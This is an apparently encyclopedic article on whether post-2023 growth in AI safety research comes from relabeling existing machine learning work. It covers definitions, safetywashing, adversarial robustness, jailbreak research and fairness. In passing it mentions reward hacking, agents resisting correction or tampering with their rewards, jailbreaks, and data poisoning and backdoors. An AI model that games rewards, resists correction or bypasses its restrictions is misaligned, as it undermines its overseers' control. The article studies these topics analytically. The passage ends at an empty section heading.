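# Relabeling of existing machine learning work as AI safety after 2023

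## What relabeling is, and why the safety label became worth having

AI safety is the usual name for research that aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Since 2023 the number of papers, researchers and grants under that name has risen steeply. Part of the rise is new work, and part may be *relabeling*, in which researchers describe as AI safety something they would have done anyway, with the same questions, methods and results. The split depends heavily on how safety is defined. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) sorted conference papers using a broad definition. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, with Serena Oduro, 2026) sorted many of the same papers using a narrow one, and only about a quarter of the safety papers stayed in the category.

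### Four ways for a count to grow

*Relabeling* means presenting existing research as AI safety work without changing the research. For example, a university group that has spent ten years making speech recognition cope with background noise might, in 2024, change the opening line of its abstracts from "robust speech recognition" to "safe AI" while running the same experiments on the same recordings. *Redirection* means that existing researchers take up problems that bear on AI safety, as the group would if it dropped speech and started testing whether a language model's written reasoning gives the true grounds for its answers. *New entry* is work by people or organisations that did no comparable research before, as when three cosmologists leave physics and found a nonprofit to study sabotage by coding agents. *Scope change* is a change in what gets counted as AI safety. For example, a directory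 of 40 safety organisations might grow to 70 the next year because its editor decided to admit firms that sell bias audits, even though nobody founded a new organisation.

Suppose a yearly count of AI safety papers rises from 100 to 400. Of the 300 extra papers, 120 come from relabeling, 80 from scope change, 60 from redirection and 40 from new entry. Only the last two add safety work, so the count quadruples while the amount of work doubles, from 100 papers to 200.

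Real counts don't include such a breakdown. Relabeling is the hardest part to measure because its definition depends on what the researchers would have done without the label, which nobody can observe. The nearest substitute is to compare what a group published before and after it adopted the label.

Whether the speech group's new abstract is wrong depends on the definition of AI safety. A *broad definition* covers work on any harm or failure of AI systems, including robustness, fairness and explainability. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that maps research, uses such a definition. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* requires a paper's subject to bear directly on getting AI systems to perform their intended functions "with minimal adverse side effects". Noise-tolerant speech recognition could plausibly meet that requirement.

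A *narrow definition* limits AI safety to misalignment (systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend), misuse, loss of control, and catastrophic risk from highly capable systems. Silva used a similar definition and classed robustness and explanation for ordinary deployed models separately, so that general gains in reliability would not count as safety.

*Catastrophic-risk work*, which mainly aims to prevent large-scale disaster from advanced AI, is a smaller set still. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026), a tally of papers at three large machine learning conferences, also uses a narrow definition. It does not score papers for their effect on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse), and it warns that the tally can include papers only vaguely related to realistic AI risks.

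### The label before 2023

Engineers had a settled use for the word "safety" long before anyone applied it to machine learning. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) describes system safety, a discipline that has dealt with software in hazardous settings for decades. Its practitioners identify hazards and try to eliminate or control them through design and management. They treat safety as a property of the whole system of software, interface, operators and surrounding organisation. Dobbe complains that AI researchers tend to confuse safety with the reliability of a model. On his view, much robustness research would not count as safety work, whatever its bearing on catastrophe, because it considers only the model.

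A separate community came to AI safety out of concern about existential risk. Roytburg and Miller trace it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Bostrom argued that superintelligent AI could turn out so well or so badly that research on aligning it had to come first. Yudkowsky held that any superintelligence built with current methods would escape control and cause human extinction. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, took up the cause and shaped much of the field's later direction.

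In 2016 Dario Amodei and five co-authors turned these worries into a programme for machine learning researchers, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". It set out five problems:

- negative side effects, as when a cleaning robot breaks a vase because its objective leaves vases out;
- reward hacking, where a system finds a way to score well without doing the task;
- scalable oversight, or how to supervise a system when people cannot afford to check everything it does;
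- safe exploration, meaning how a system can try new actions without trying disastrous ones;
- robustness to distributional shift, which is good behaviour on inputs unlike those in training.

Researchers had worked on distributional shift for years under other names, so the agenda that shaped technical AI safety already included some existing machine learning work. A successor from 2021, "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety", included more of it, and Silva identifies that paper as the model for Roytburg and Miller's broad definition. A robustness researcher who writes "safety" today can therefore cite a well-known agenda from before ChatGPT. This counts against the simplest explanation of relabeling, that researchers broadened the term once there was money in it.

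### What changed in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 30 May 2023, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern neural network research, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Around the same time, Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute (the British one is now called the AI Security Institute). In February 2025, shortly after 96 experts produced an International AI Safety Report, Dobbe described safety as the central value in the main efforts to govern AI.

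Researchers who wanted a grant, a workshop or officials to listen to them now had a practical reason to use the word "safety". Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that what people include in safety affects which risks get priority, where funding goes, whose expertise counts and what kind of regulation follows.

Silva places the sharpest turn in safety publishing between 2023 and 2024. That timing fits relabeling and redirection equally well, because ChatGPT's release both made the safety label valuable and gave researchers something new to study. Before then, few people outside the large companies had reason to ask how a general-purpose chatbot might mislead its users or be turned against them. Telling the two explanations apart therefore requires evidence from the work itself, field by field.

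### Concept creep

Fearnley and Habli, of the University of York, are mainly concerned with the meaning of the word. They borrow the idea of concept creep from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who in 2016 described how concepts of harm tend to widen over time. Haslam gives the example of bullying, which researchers in the 1970s used to mean aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and aimed at someone with less power. The term then crept *vertically*, to milder cases such as unrepeated or unintended acts, and *horizontally*, to different kinds of case, such as the treatment of adults at work or intimidation online.

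Fearnley and Habli use the definition of safety from safety science as their starting point for showing that the concept has moved. In that field, a system is safe when it poses no unacceptable risk of harm. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, and what counts as acceptable varies by industry. Harm can be to human health, property or the environment, and harm to health chiefly means death, injury and severe psychological damage such as trauma. They give three reasons for starting with this definition: many authors already regard AI safety as an extension of safety science, industrial standards such as IEC 61508 contain it, and people in the field broadly agree on what it means.

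Against that baseline, AI safety has expanded vertically to include low mood, emotional dependence on chatbots and compulsive use of social media. Some researchers now propose a mental health category in safety tests for language models. Horizontally, it has expanded to include systemic injustice. The British government's discussion paper for the 2023 summit had a category for societal harms, including bias and disruption to labour markets, alongside misuse and loss of control. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, asked the government that year for an "expansive" definition. Governments and campaigners were widening the term from outside the field, often because they wanted present-day harms on the agenda, and this did not require machine learning researchers to rename anything.

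The other horizontal addition is existential risk. In safety science, a superintelligence escaping human control is as new to the concept of safety as a discriminatory hiring algorithm. One could object that extinction is the most severe harm to human health, so including it did not require a broader definition. Fearnley and Habli answer that the worry about existential risk extends beyond death to humanity losing its agency and its capacity to create things of value, which safety engineers never set out to assess. This answer is reasonable, but it leaves extinction itself closer to the old concept than their scheme suggests.

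Fearnley and Habli's conclusion depends heavily on their choice of baseline. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, hold that the catastrophic reading is as old as the phrase "AI safety". Someone who starts from the phrase will therefore see fairness research as a later addition, while someone who starts from engineering will see both fairness research and work on catastrophic risk that way. Neither starting point is obviously right, and people who accuse a field of borrowing the safety label usually assume one of them. Fearnley and Habli also rely on a selection of documents and quotations, which establishes that people use the word in these wider senses but not how common each sense was in any given year.

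They decline to call the result progress or regress. In their account, the wider concept encourages developers to consider more of the ways a system can do damage and to specify which harms they mean when they argue that a product is safe, but it has also led to overload and quarrels. After the Bletchley summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas said its declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared this to asking the American workplace safety regulator to prevent discrimination and layoffs as well.

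Fearnley and Habli think the main cause is the technology. Systems that adapt, hold conversations and reach millions of people can do kinds of harm that older machines could not. If that is right, a topic can become a safety topic without any change in researchers' work on it, and their use of the new name would accurately reflect a change in the world.

### If all harm reduction is safety

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the best definition of AI safety is a broad one. Under their "Safety Conception", a research project counts as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They expect most safety researchers to agree with this when asked, but they think that in practice the field treats bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal and future catastrophe as central.

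They say openly that they are asking which concept of AI safety it would be best to have. They judge each candidate by whether it explains why the standard examples of safety research belong together and whether it helps to reduce harm.

On the first purpose, they point out that most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models. Adversarial attacks, training on human preferences and the study of a model's internal workings have no deep connection with catastrophe in particular. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training text. Two papers could report similar experiments, with only one describing its contribution in terms of more capable future systems, and that framing would add nothing to the findings. This is awkward for anyone who polices the label, because if work counts as safety research on the basis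 of its framing, researchers will learn to supply that framing.

On the second purpose, Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three imagined research communities. The first ranks projects purely by how much harm they can be expected to prevent. The second considers only catastrophic harms from future systems, and the third considers only projects that use engineering methods. They argue that the first community would prevent more harm because the other two reject good projects without considering their merits.

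If they are right, much of the alleged relabeling is correct labeling. A fairness researcher who starts to write "AI safety" in 2024 would have been doing safety research all along. Their definition still excludes some work, because it depends on a project's aim. The speech group from earlier would qualify only if it were trying to prevent harm, not if it simply wanted fewer transcription errors. Work on whether an automated decision is legitimate, or on how AI might improve political representation, is also excluded when its goal isn't to reduce harm.

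One worry is that catastrophic risk would get less attention in such a field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that it would lose only its automatic priority. Work on catastrophe would still rank first on merit if it prevented more harm than the alternatives, though they suspect it does not. How reassuring this is depends on whether funders can compare a bias audit with research on loss of control, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini say little about how to do that.

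Even a reader who accepts the whole argument still needs a narrow count. Ranking projects by the harm they prevent requires knowing how many people already work on each harm, because the first hundred researchers on a problem usually achieve more than the fiftieth hundred. Suppose a survey finds 5,000 safety researchers, of whom 4,800 study bias, privacy and reliability. All 5,000 may deserve the name, but someone asking how neglected catastrophic risk is needs to start from the other 200, because the larger figure would make the field look crowded. The figure of 200 is probably a little low, since some of the 4,800 will produce results that also help against catastrophe, but it is far closer than 5,000.

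### Safetywashing

"Safetywashing", a harsher word for misuse of the label, was in circulation before ChatGPT. Scholl (2022) proposed it by analogy with greenwashing in *Safetywashing*, a short post of 1 July 2022 on LessWrong, a web forum where much of the existential-risk community writes. His example of greenwashing was the oil company Chevron, which kept a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California and, according to a book hostile to the company, spent little on the preserve and many millions on advertising it. Scholl expected something similar in AI, because more people would have a reason to present their projects as friendlier to alignment than they were as the field drew more resources. His one example in AI was a company that planned to train models to operate every software interface in the world and described this as the "safest path to general intelligence".

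Scholl may not have been the first to use the word. A commenter remembered hearing it often in AI ethics circles in 2018, and Scholl replied that he had searched beforehand and found little.

In the same thread, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, recommended an early remedy for safetywashing, a questionnaire in which authors who claim to reduce existential risk explain how their paper does so. Another commenter predicted that this would backfire, because almost any paper can be connected to existential risk at a high enough level of abstraction, and researchers with nothing to say about safety would feel pressed to say something on a standard form. If so, the questionnaire would lead to more relabeling.

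Relabeling is easy to confuse with safetywashing, but only safetywashing implies misrepresentation. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), for instance, applies the word to gains in general capability that developers present as advances in safety. Relabeling implies only that the work would have been the same under its old name, and the person who does it may be sincere or, on Harding and Kirk-Giannini's view, correct. Scholl's company had no earlier research to rename, so if his suspicion was right, it was safetywashing but not relabeling. The speech group would only be relabeling its work if its members honestly believe that a system which mishears people is unsafe.

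## Adversarial robustness: from image classifiers to language models

*Adversarial robustness* is a model's ability to behave correctly on inputs designed to make it fail, which researchers call adversarial examples. Robustness research had a large literature, standard methods and a precise objective well before ChatGPT, so it is a good field for comparing work from before and after the safety label became valuable.

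The best-known adversarial example is an altered photograph of a panda from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy changed the photograph's pixels by an amount too small to see, and GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled the result a gibbon. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces the example.

The researchers computed whether raising or lowering each pixel value slightly would increase the classifier's error, then moved every value by the same tiny amount in the direction that increased it. Changing one value this way has almost no effect, but a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. Because the changes all push the output the same way, together they can change the classifier's answer. Random noise of the same size has little effect because its changes mostly cancel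 out.

### The worst-case objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the attacker's problem and the defender's problem as one formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ is its correct label, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution the images come from. The loss $L$ grows as the model's answer gets worse, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters. The attacker adds a change $\delta$ from a permitted set $S$, usually all changes that alter each pixel value by at most a small amount. The inner maximum is the highest loss the attacker can cause on one image. In the outer minimum, the defender searches for parameters that make this worst-case loss, averaged over images, as low as possible. Ordinary training also minimizes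 the average loss, but without the attacker's changes.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with an attack that takes many small steps, and trained the network on the altered images. Their best network for handwritten digits still classified more than 89% of images correctly under the strongest attacks they tried. On CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, accuracy was only 46%. A network with almost no loss under this objective would withstand every change in $S$, but might not withstand a change outside $S$, such as a sticker over part of the picture.

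### Security first, safety later

Mądry and colleagues gave security as their main reason, citing self-driving cars, face recognition and malware detection. Goodfellow and colleagues were also interested in generalisation. Neither motive was related to advanced AI. A classifier that mistakes a panda for a gibbon after an invisible change has probably not learned what a panda is, however well it scores on ordinary tests. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on adversarial examples as well as clean ones, its error on clean images fell from 0.94% to 0.84%.

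*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), the agenda that brought safety to machine learning researchers, defined its subject as accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. Attacks by malicious adversaries fell outside this scope. The paper mentions them only near the end, under "security", in a list of related topics that also includes privacy and fairness.

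"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" included distributional shift, with speech recognition as one example. The paper drew on first-hand experience of systems that were trained on clean recordings and made confident mistakes on noisy ones, and it proposed a speech system that "knows when it is uncertain" as a demonstration project. The imaginary speech group in the previous section could therefore have cited this founding agenda in 2016 for almost exactly the work it was doing.

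This proposal belongs to uncertainty estimation, which tries to make a model's stated confidence match how often it is right, so that it can hand doubtful cases to a person. Safe reinforcement learning is another older safety topic. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error, and some errors cause serious damage. A robot helicopter that tries a random manoeuvre, for example, may crash. Researchers had proposed optimising worst-case instead of average performance, learning from demonstrations, practising in simulation, and restricting the system to states from which it can recover. Amodei and colleagues called safe exploration arguably the most studied of their five problems. Researchers in this field used "safe" in paper titles long before 2023, so finding the word in one of their recent abstracts is weak evidence of relabeling.

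Safety papers began to cover adversarial examples soon afterwards. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) covers attacks and defences, and *AI safety* (2020), a quantitative survey of the field, lists adversarial robustness as a topic. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, the 2021 agenda, also includes robustness as a safety problem. Two of its four authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had helped write the 2016 agenda, and a third, Nicholas Carlini, was known for his attacks on image classifiers.

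The relabeling was never complete. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) still treats the two as separate traditions and observes that researchers have studied many central safety problems mainly without an attacker in mind. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, describes robustness as often necessary for safety but not sufficient. That seems right, since a model that reliably does what a bioterrorist asks is robust in one sense but still unsafe.

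### A map from before the surge

*Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) provides a useful baseline. Toner and Acharya worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose Map of Science groups publications by their citations to one another. The clusters they used predate the map's August 2021 update, which came more than a year before ChatGPT.

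They used three summaries of safety research to draw up search terms for robustness, interpretability (how a model's workings produce its outputs) and reward learning (getting a system to infer its goal from people). They found 42 clusters of papers in which at least 5% contained a search term and at least half were about AI. After reading titles, they kept 13 clusters. They judged a random sample of papers from each and dropped any cluster in which less than 40% were relevant, which left eight clusters and 15,197 papers.

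| Area | Main content of the cluster | Papers | Estimated relevant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Adversarial examples | 4,406 | 96% |
| Robustness | Adversarial examples, poisoned training data, backdoors | 967 | 82% |
| Robustness | Testing and verification | 781 | 79% |
| Interpretability | Making models easier to understand | 3,521 | 86% |
| Interpretability | Extracting decision rules from neural networks | 1,483 | 79% |
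| Reward learning | Robots learning from and working with people | 2,252 | 68% |
| Reward learning | Inferring goals from behaviour or feedback | 1,352 | 81% or 56% |
| Reward learning | People teaching robots | 435 | 62% or 59% |

The shares have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and Toner and Acharya give inconsistent figures for two reward-learning clusters. In their data, robustness is the largest and most cohesive of the three areas, with roughly 5,600 relevant papers. Almost none appeared before 2014, and the number rose steeply from around 2017, when the safety label still brought little benefit.

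We don't know how many of these papers called themselves safety research, because Toner and Acharya selected them by subject. Their search terms for robustness included "adversarial example" and "machine learning security" but not "AI safety". They also found a separate cluster of 1,268 papers on AI risk and the future of AI, whose second most cited publication was "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Since citations determine the clusters, people working on adversarial examples were probably citing one another much more than they cited the safety agenda. This is weak evidence, because a robustness paper can cite the agenda and still be grouped with other robustness papers, but it is consistent with most researchers in the field not seeing their work as safety research.

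### "Safety all along"

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) offers the best reply to the charge of relabeling. It argues that robustness and reliability were part of AI safety from the start, and that the recent habit of equating AI safety with existential risk is what needs explaining.

They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research, Web of Science and Scopus, for papers that combined a term for AI or machine learning with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align" and a term for a stage of a system's life. This produced 2,666 papers, and following citations from 11 influential papers added 117 more. They then excluded papers that were not mainly about AI, that applied only to one narrow domain, or whose stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI algorithms. This left 383 papers, about one in seven.

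Of the eight types of risk, noise and outliers has the most papers, such as those on classifiers that keep working when some training labels are wrong. Lack of monitoring, which includes most interpretability work, and misspecified systems are the next largest groups. Adversarial attacks rank only sixth. The smallest group, undesirable behaviour, contains the theoretical work on agents that resist correction or tamper with their own rewards, and the few papers directly about existential risk. When Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh mapped which terms occur together, safe reinforcement learning and adversarial attacks each formed a separate cluster.

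They see nearly all of this work as established engineering. Robustness to noise corresponds to reliability engineering, safe reinforcement learning to control theory, and defence against attacks to cybersecurity. Calling such work safety would be normal in aviation or nuclear power.

The dates of the papers support their case. The search closed on 1 November 2023, the first day of the Bletchley summit, so hardly any of the 383 papers can be a response to the money and attention that followed. The rule about motivation also means that these papers gave safety as a reason when doing so brought little advantage.

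However, the search can't show that robustness belongs to safety, because "robust" was one of the search terms. Dobbe's complaint that AI researchers confuse safety with reliability also applies to the aviation analogy, since an aircraft component can work exactly as specified and still contribute to a crash.

Anyone who uses this reply to defend the growth figures faces a further difficulty, because if robustness research was always safety research, the counts for the early years must include it too. If research on language-model safety rises from 20 papers a year to 100 while robustness research stays at 300, the count without robustness grows fivefold, but the count with it grows by only a quarter, from 320 to 400. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh may well be right to call robustness research safety, but if they are, much less of the field is new.

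### From pixels to prompts

After 2023 much of the field turned to language models, and especially to *jailbreaks*, inputs that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Carlini's work covers both periods. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), he and David Wagner studied attacks on image classifiers and measured how far an altered image was from the original. In the subtitle of *Position* (2025), Rando, Zhang, Carlini and colleagues wrote that adversarial machine learning for language models "is not making any progress". The comparison of the two periods below relies mainly on their paper.

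| | Image classifiers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker may change | Pixels, within a small fixed limit | Any text, and sometimes the model's parameters |
| How researchers find attacks | Mostly by algorithm, following the loss | Algorithms and human ingenuity |
| What counts as success | A wrong label | A harmful answer, as a person or another model judges it |
| Typical harm at stake | A misread image | Help with weapons or cyberattacks, or unauthorised actions by an agent |

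Much of the work on image classifiers carried over to language models. In both periods, an attacker picks the input, researchers report how often attacks succeed, and developers train models on attacks they already know about. Overconfidence in new defences also persisted. Rando and colleagues recall that many published defences for image classifiers failed under proper testing, and they find the same with several defences for language models.

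Research on language models had to drop the limit on how much an attacker can change the input. The limit makes sense for images because if someone swaps a photograph of a cat for one of a dog, a classifier that says "dog" is correct. But a language model that gives instructions for building a bomb has failed whatever the user typed, so researchers have no natural way to restrict the input. Some also let the attacker retrain the model, which would have made the image problem trivial because anyone who can retrain a classifier can make it inaccurate.

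Without that limit, the old methods work less well. Words, unlike pixel values, can't be changed by tiny amounts, so an algorithm has much less guidance about which change to try next. In early 2025, people working by hand still found worse failures than algorithms did. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) describes how this affected a method of checking evaluations. Researchers used to give the attack an unlimited budget, and if it still failed against an image classifier, the evaluation was faulty. Against the language models of the time, even unlimited automated attacks often failed without considerable manual effort, so a failed attack was no longer good evidence of a faulty evaluation.

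Measurement also became less reliable with the move to language models. Researchers can easily count an image classifier's wrong labels, but someone has to judge whether a language model's answer is harmful, and researchers commonly leave that to another language model. Many of these automated judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless.

All this is hard to reconcile with relabeling, because both the critical and the favourable accounts of the field describe a change in the work itself. Rando and colleagues think the field has become less rigorous, but they also report the more favourable view that researchers have moved on from toy problems and are finally working on real security.

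"Unlearning" is an example of the reverse of relabeling, where the name stays the same but the problem changes. The word originally meant removing the influence of one data point from a trained model, for which exact methods exist. Researchers now also use it for removing a whole subject, such as dangerous knowledge about bioweapons, while keeping ordinary biology.

Some papers are harder to classify. One might contribute a faster way to search over text and use harmful requests only because a standard benchmark contains them. Rando and colleagues want authors to state whether they are studying a real security problem or trying to advance scientific understanding, which would make such papers much easier to sort.

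### A rule that depends on the test system

Silva had to separate reliability research from safety research, and did so by type of model. Papers on adversarial robustness count as reliability if they study narrow vision models and as safety if they study language models or agents.

A laboratory might publish ten papers on automated attacks against image classifiers in 2021 and ten on automated attacks against chatbots in 2025. Under this rule, its safety output rises from zero to ten, even if the researchers, the algorithm and the reason for the work are the same. A broad count would record ten papers in each year. The choice of rule matters because red-teaming and adversarial robustness make up about a quarter of the papers that Silva classes as safety.

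The rule uses the type of model as a rough stand-in for the harm at stake. This is sensible to a degree, because a general-purpose model can give dangerous help that an image classifier can't, so the same attack can matter more when the target is a chatbot. But the rule also counts a jailbreak that produces rude jokes as safety work while excluding an attack that makes a car misread a stop sign, which could do more harm.

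The narrow count excludes most older safety topics. Of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had called safety and that Silva could match, 31% fell under reliability, which includes uncertainty estimation, and 32% fell under general machine learning, including work on conservative reinforcement learning. If a later count includes these topics again, the wider scope alone will make its total jump.

### What the authors' earlier papers could settle

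On this evidence, most work on jailbreaks, attacks against agents and models that resist harmful retraining is either redirection by robustness researchers or new entry by researchers from elsewhere. This does not mean that most of it is catastrophic-risk work, since many of these papers deal with output that ordinary content filters are meant to catch.

Relabeling is more plausible where the test system stayed the same. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) calls distribution shift "inherently linked to AI safety" and defines safety to include security, fairness, trustworthiness and "AI democracy". Under a definition that broad, almost any paper on models given unfamiliar data could be labeled AI safety. However, the definition alone isn't evidence of how many researchers have used it to relabel their work.

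Publication records could settle much of this. A reviewer could identify everyone who published a robustness paper under the safety label in 2024 or 2025, collect their papers from 2018 to 2022, and remove the titles and introductions from both sets. Readers would then compare the attacker's permitted actions, the method, the measure of success and the harm tested. If they can't tell the later papers from the earlier ones, only the label has changed. If only the target model differs, they could check whether any conclusion depends on that model being a language model.

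Researchers' publication records would also help show whether they changed topics or mainly renamed their work. If they changed topics, their output on image classifiers should have fallen as their output on language models rose. If they mainly renamed their work, papers on small changes to images should have continued at about the old rate, with "safety" appearing in the abstracts from about 2023.

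## Fairness research and the safety label

A common claim about the growth of AI safety is that fairness researchers now present their work as safety research. Fairness researchers study whether a system treats some groups of people worse than others, typically by comparing error rates. Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on loans, and it turns down 100 of the 1,000 applicants who would have repaid in one group and 200 of the 1,000 in another. The rate of wrongful refusal is 10% for the first group and 20% for the second, even if the model's overall accuracy is high. Researchers might then look for the cause in the training data, or propose a training method that narrows the gap and report how much it reduces accuracy.

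Fairness is the largest part of *AI ethics*, research on harms AI systems do to people and groups, such as discrimination, privacy loss and unaccountable decisions. In Silva's count of conference papers, 42% of ethics papers are about fairness and discrimination, and 23% are about privacy. The field's two main conferences, FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (on AI, ethics and society), both began in 2018, but about two thirds of the ethics papers Silva counted appeared at general conferences on machine learning and language processing. Safety papers also compete for space at those general conferences, so a change of label would probably help an author most there.

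### Did fairness papers change their name?

Silva found that ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7% of accepted conference papers from 2020 to 2025. That share should have fallen as safety rose if fairness researchers had left for safety in large numbers. The number of ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 over the same period, and fairness remained near 40% of them, so the number of fairness papers roughly quadrupled too.

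This rules out an exodus, but it is weak evidence about relabeling, because Silva used a language model to sort papers by subject. The sorting rules place work on social bias in language models under ethics unless it studies bias mainly as a safety problem of advanced models, for instance by testing whether a chatbot is harmless. A fairness paper that only added "safe AI" to its first line would probably still have been classed as ethics. Silva acknowledges that the rule makes part of the result true by construction, and so added measures that do not depend on the class.

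For each ethics or safety paper that deals substantially with race, the model recorded whether the abstract describes the racial harm in the language of safety, ethics, both or neither. Of the 254 abstracts, 245 used only the language of ethics, 6 used neither, and only 3 used any safety terms. One of those three papers draws on the history of road safety to argue for a community-based idea of AI safety, so it openly disputes the definition rather than borrowing the label.

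Some of the 254 papers date from before 2023, when researchers had little to gain from the word "safety". The papers on language models and other generative systems are a better test of whether fairness researchers took up the label. There are about 79 of them, nearly half from 2025, and 76 describe the harm in ethics terms. These researchers studied the same systems as safety researchers when the label was valuable, and they could easily have adopted it.

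Silva also points to papers on harm from safety measures, such as toxicity filters that disadvantage speakers of African American English. These papers frame the problem as one of ethics, even though their subject was an obvious reason to write about safety. However, all but one of Silva's examples appeared in 2022 or earlier, so they offer limited evidence about relabeling after 2023.

Another check is to look for ethics vocabulary in the safety papers. Only 8.8% of the papers in Silva's safety class, about 190, use it. This figure, unlike the one for race, depends on how Silva defined the class. Even if all 190 were renamed ethics papers, which is very unlikely, they would be few compared with the 4,226 papers that stayed in the ethics class. This check would miss papers whose researchers replaced every ethics term, but that is hard to do in an abstract about discrimination.

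This evidence has gaps. Race is only one topic within fairness, and 55% of the race-focused papers appeared at ethics conferences, where researchers gain least from the safety label. Papers on gender or disability might show a different pattern, as might the more mathematical fairness papers. Silva read only titles and abstracts from main conference tracks, so would have missed a researcher who wrote "fairness" in the abstract and "safety" in the grant application. The ethics share at the general conferences also fell to 4.2% in 2025. Some relabeling could have contributed to that fall, though rapid growth in other kinds of paper would also lower the share.

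Roytburg and Miller found a similar separation with a different method. Only 609 of their 6,442 papers contained terms from both their safety list and their ethics list, and 83.1% of the links in their co-author network join people from the same field. But about half of the authors with two or more papers had used terms from both lists across their work, so a fair number of individuals may work in both fields or move between them. The evidence does not support the claim that fairness research as a field changed its name.

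### Fairness in databases and policy documents

Fairness research came to be labeled "safety" mainly because people other than the researchers themselves classified it that way. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* lists algorithmic fairness and gender bias, alongside data poisoning, among prominent, fast-growing clusters of safety papers. Its estimates cover articles from 2017 to 2022, so this broad definition already included fairness before ChatGPT made the label attractive. An article could be counted without using the word "safety", so any gap between this count and a narrower one would reflect a difference in scope rather than relabeling.

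Policy documents are less consistent. Britain's discussion paper for the 2023 summit included bias, but the country's AI institute later dropped the subject from its remit. AI developers publish safety frameworks, which set out what they will do if a model becomes dangerously capable. According to Silva, most concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and do not list discrimination as a trigger for action. The two exceptions are NVIDIA's, which requires review by an AI ethics committee for "unlawful discrimination at scale", and Cohere's, which covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use.

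### Responsible-AI teams

Companies moved their ethics staff around much more than researchers changed their abstracts. Before 2023, this work was usually called "responsible AI". In February 2021, for example, Google put its responsible-AI teams, some of which worked on ethics research, under a single executive, Marian Croak (Grant and Bass, 2021, *Google’s A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*).

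In early 2024 Google restructured a separate group, the Responsible Innovation team, which reviewed internal projects against the company's AI principles. OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* describes the team as Google's primary internal watchdog on AI ethics. According to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*, it lost its founder, Jen Gennai, and 90% of the team moved to "trust and safety". A Google spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form. That April, chief executive Sundar Pichai announced further moves in a note to employees, which Google published as *Building for our AI future*. Under the heading "Responsibility and safety", he wrote that the responsible-AI teams in Google Research would join Google DeepMind to be closer to the people building the models. Other responsibility teams had recently moved to trust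 and safety, where Google was investing more in AI testing.

Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, Reuters reported, citing The Information. Most of the staff went to the group that builds generative AI products. The rest joined the AI infrastructure division, according to Verdict's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team*. A spokesperson said Meta would keep investing in "safe and responsible AI development".

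None of these reports describe what the staff did afterwards, so it is unclear whether any of this was relabeling. Someone at Meta who used to check an advertising system for bias might now run the same checks on a chatbot under a new job title, or might have stopped working on bias altogether. Counting staff by department name would not distinguish between these two cases.

Such a headcount can also be too low. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that Google was moving about 90 people out of DeepMind and closer to its lobbyists, and that some employees worried about the group's independence as a result. The headline calls the group an "AI safety team", but the article calls it a "responsibility team". Darth Sahara (2026), in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, a Russian news report on the same move, adds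 that these 90 specialists assess the risks of Google's Gemini models, including chemical, biological and nuclear threats. Google was therefore doing some of its catastrophic-risk testing under a name that many people associate with ethics.

### Problems that belong to both fields

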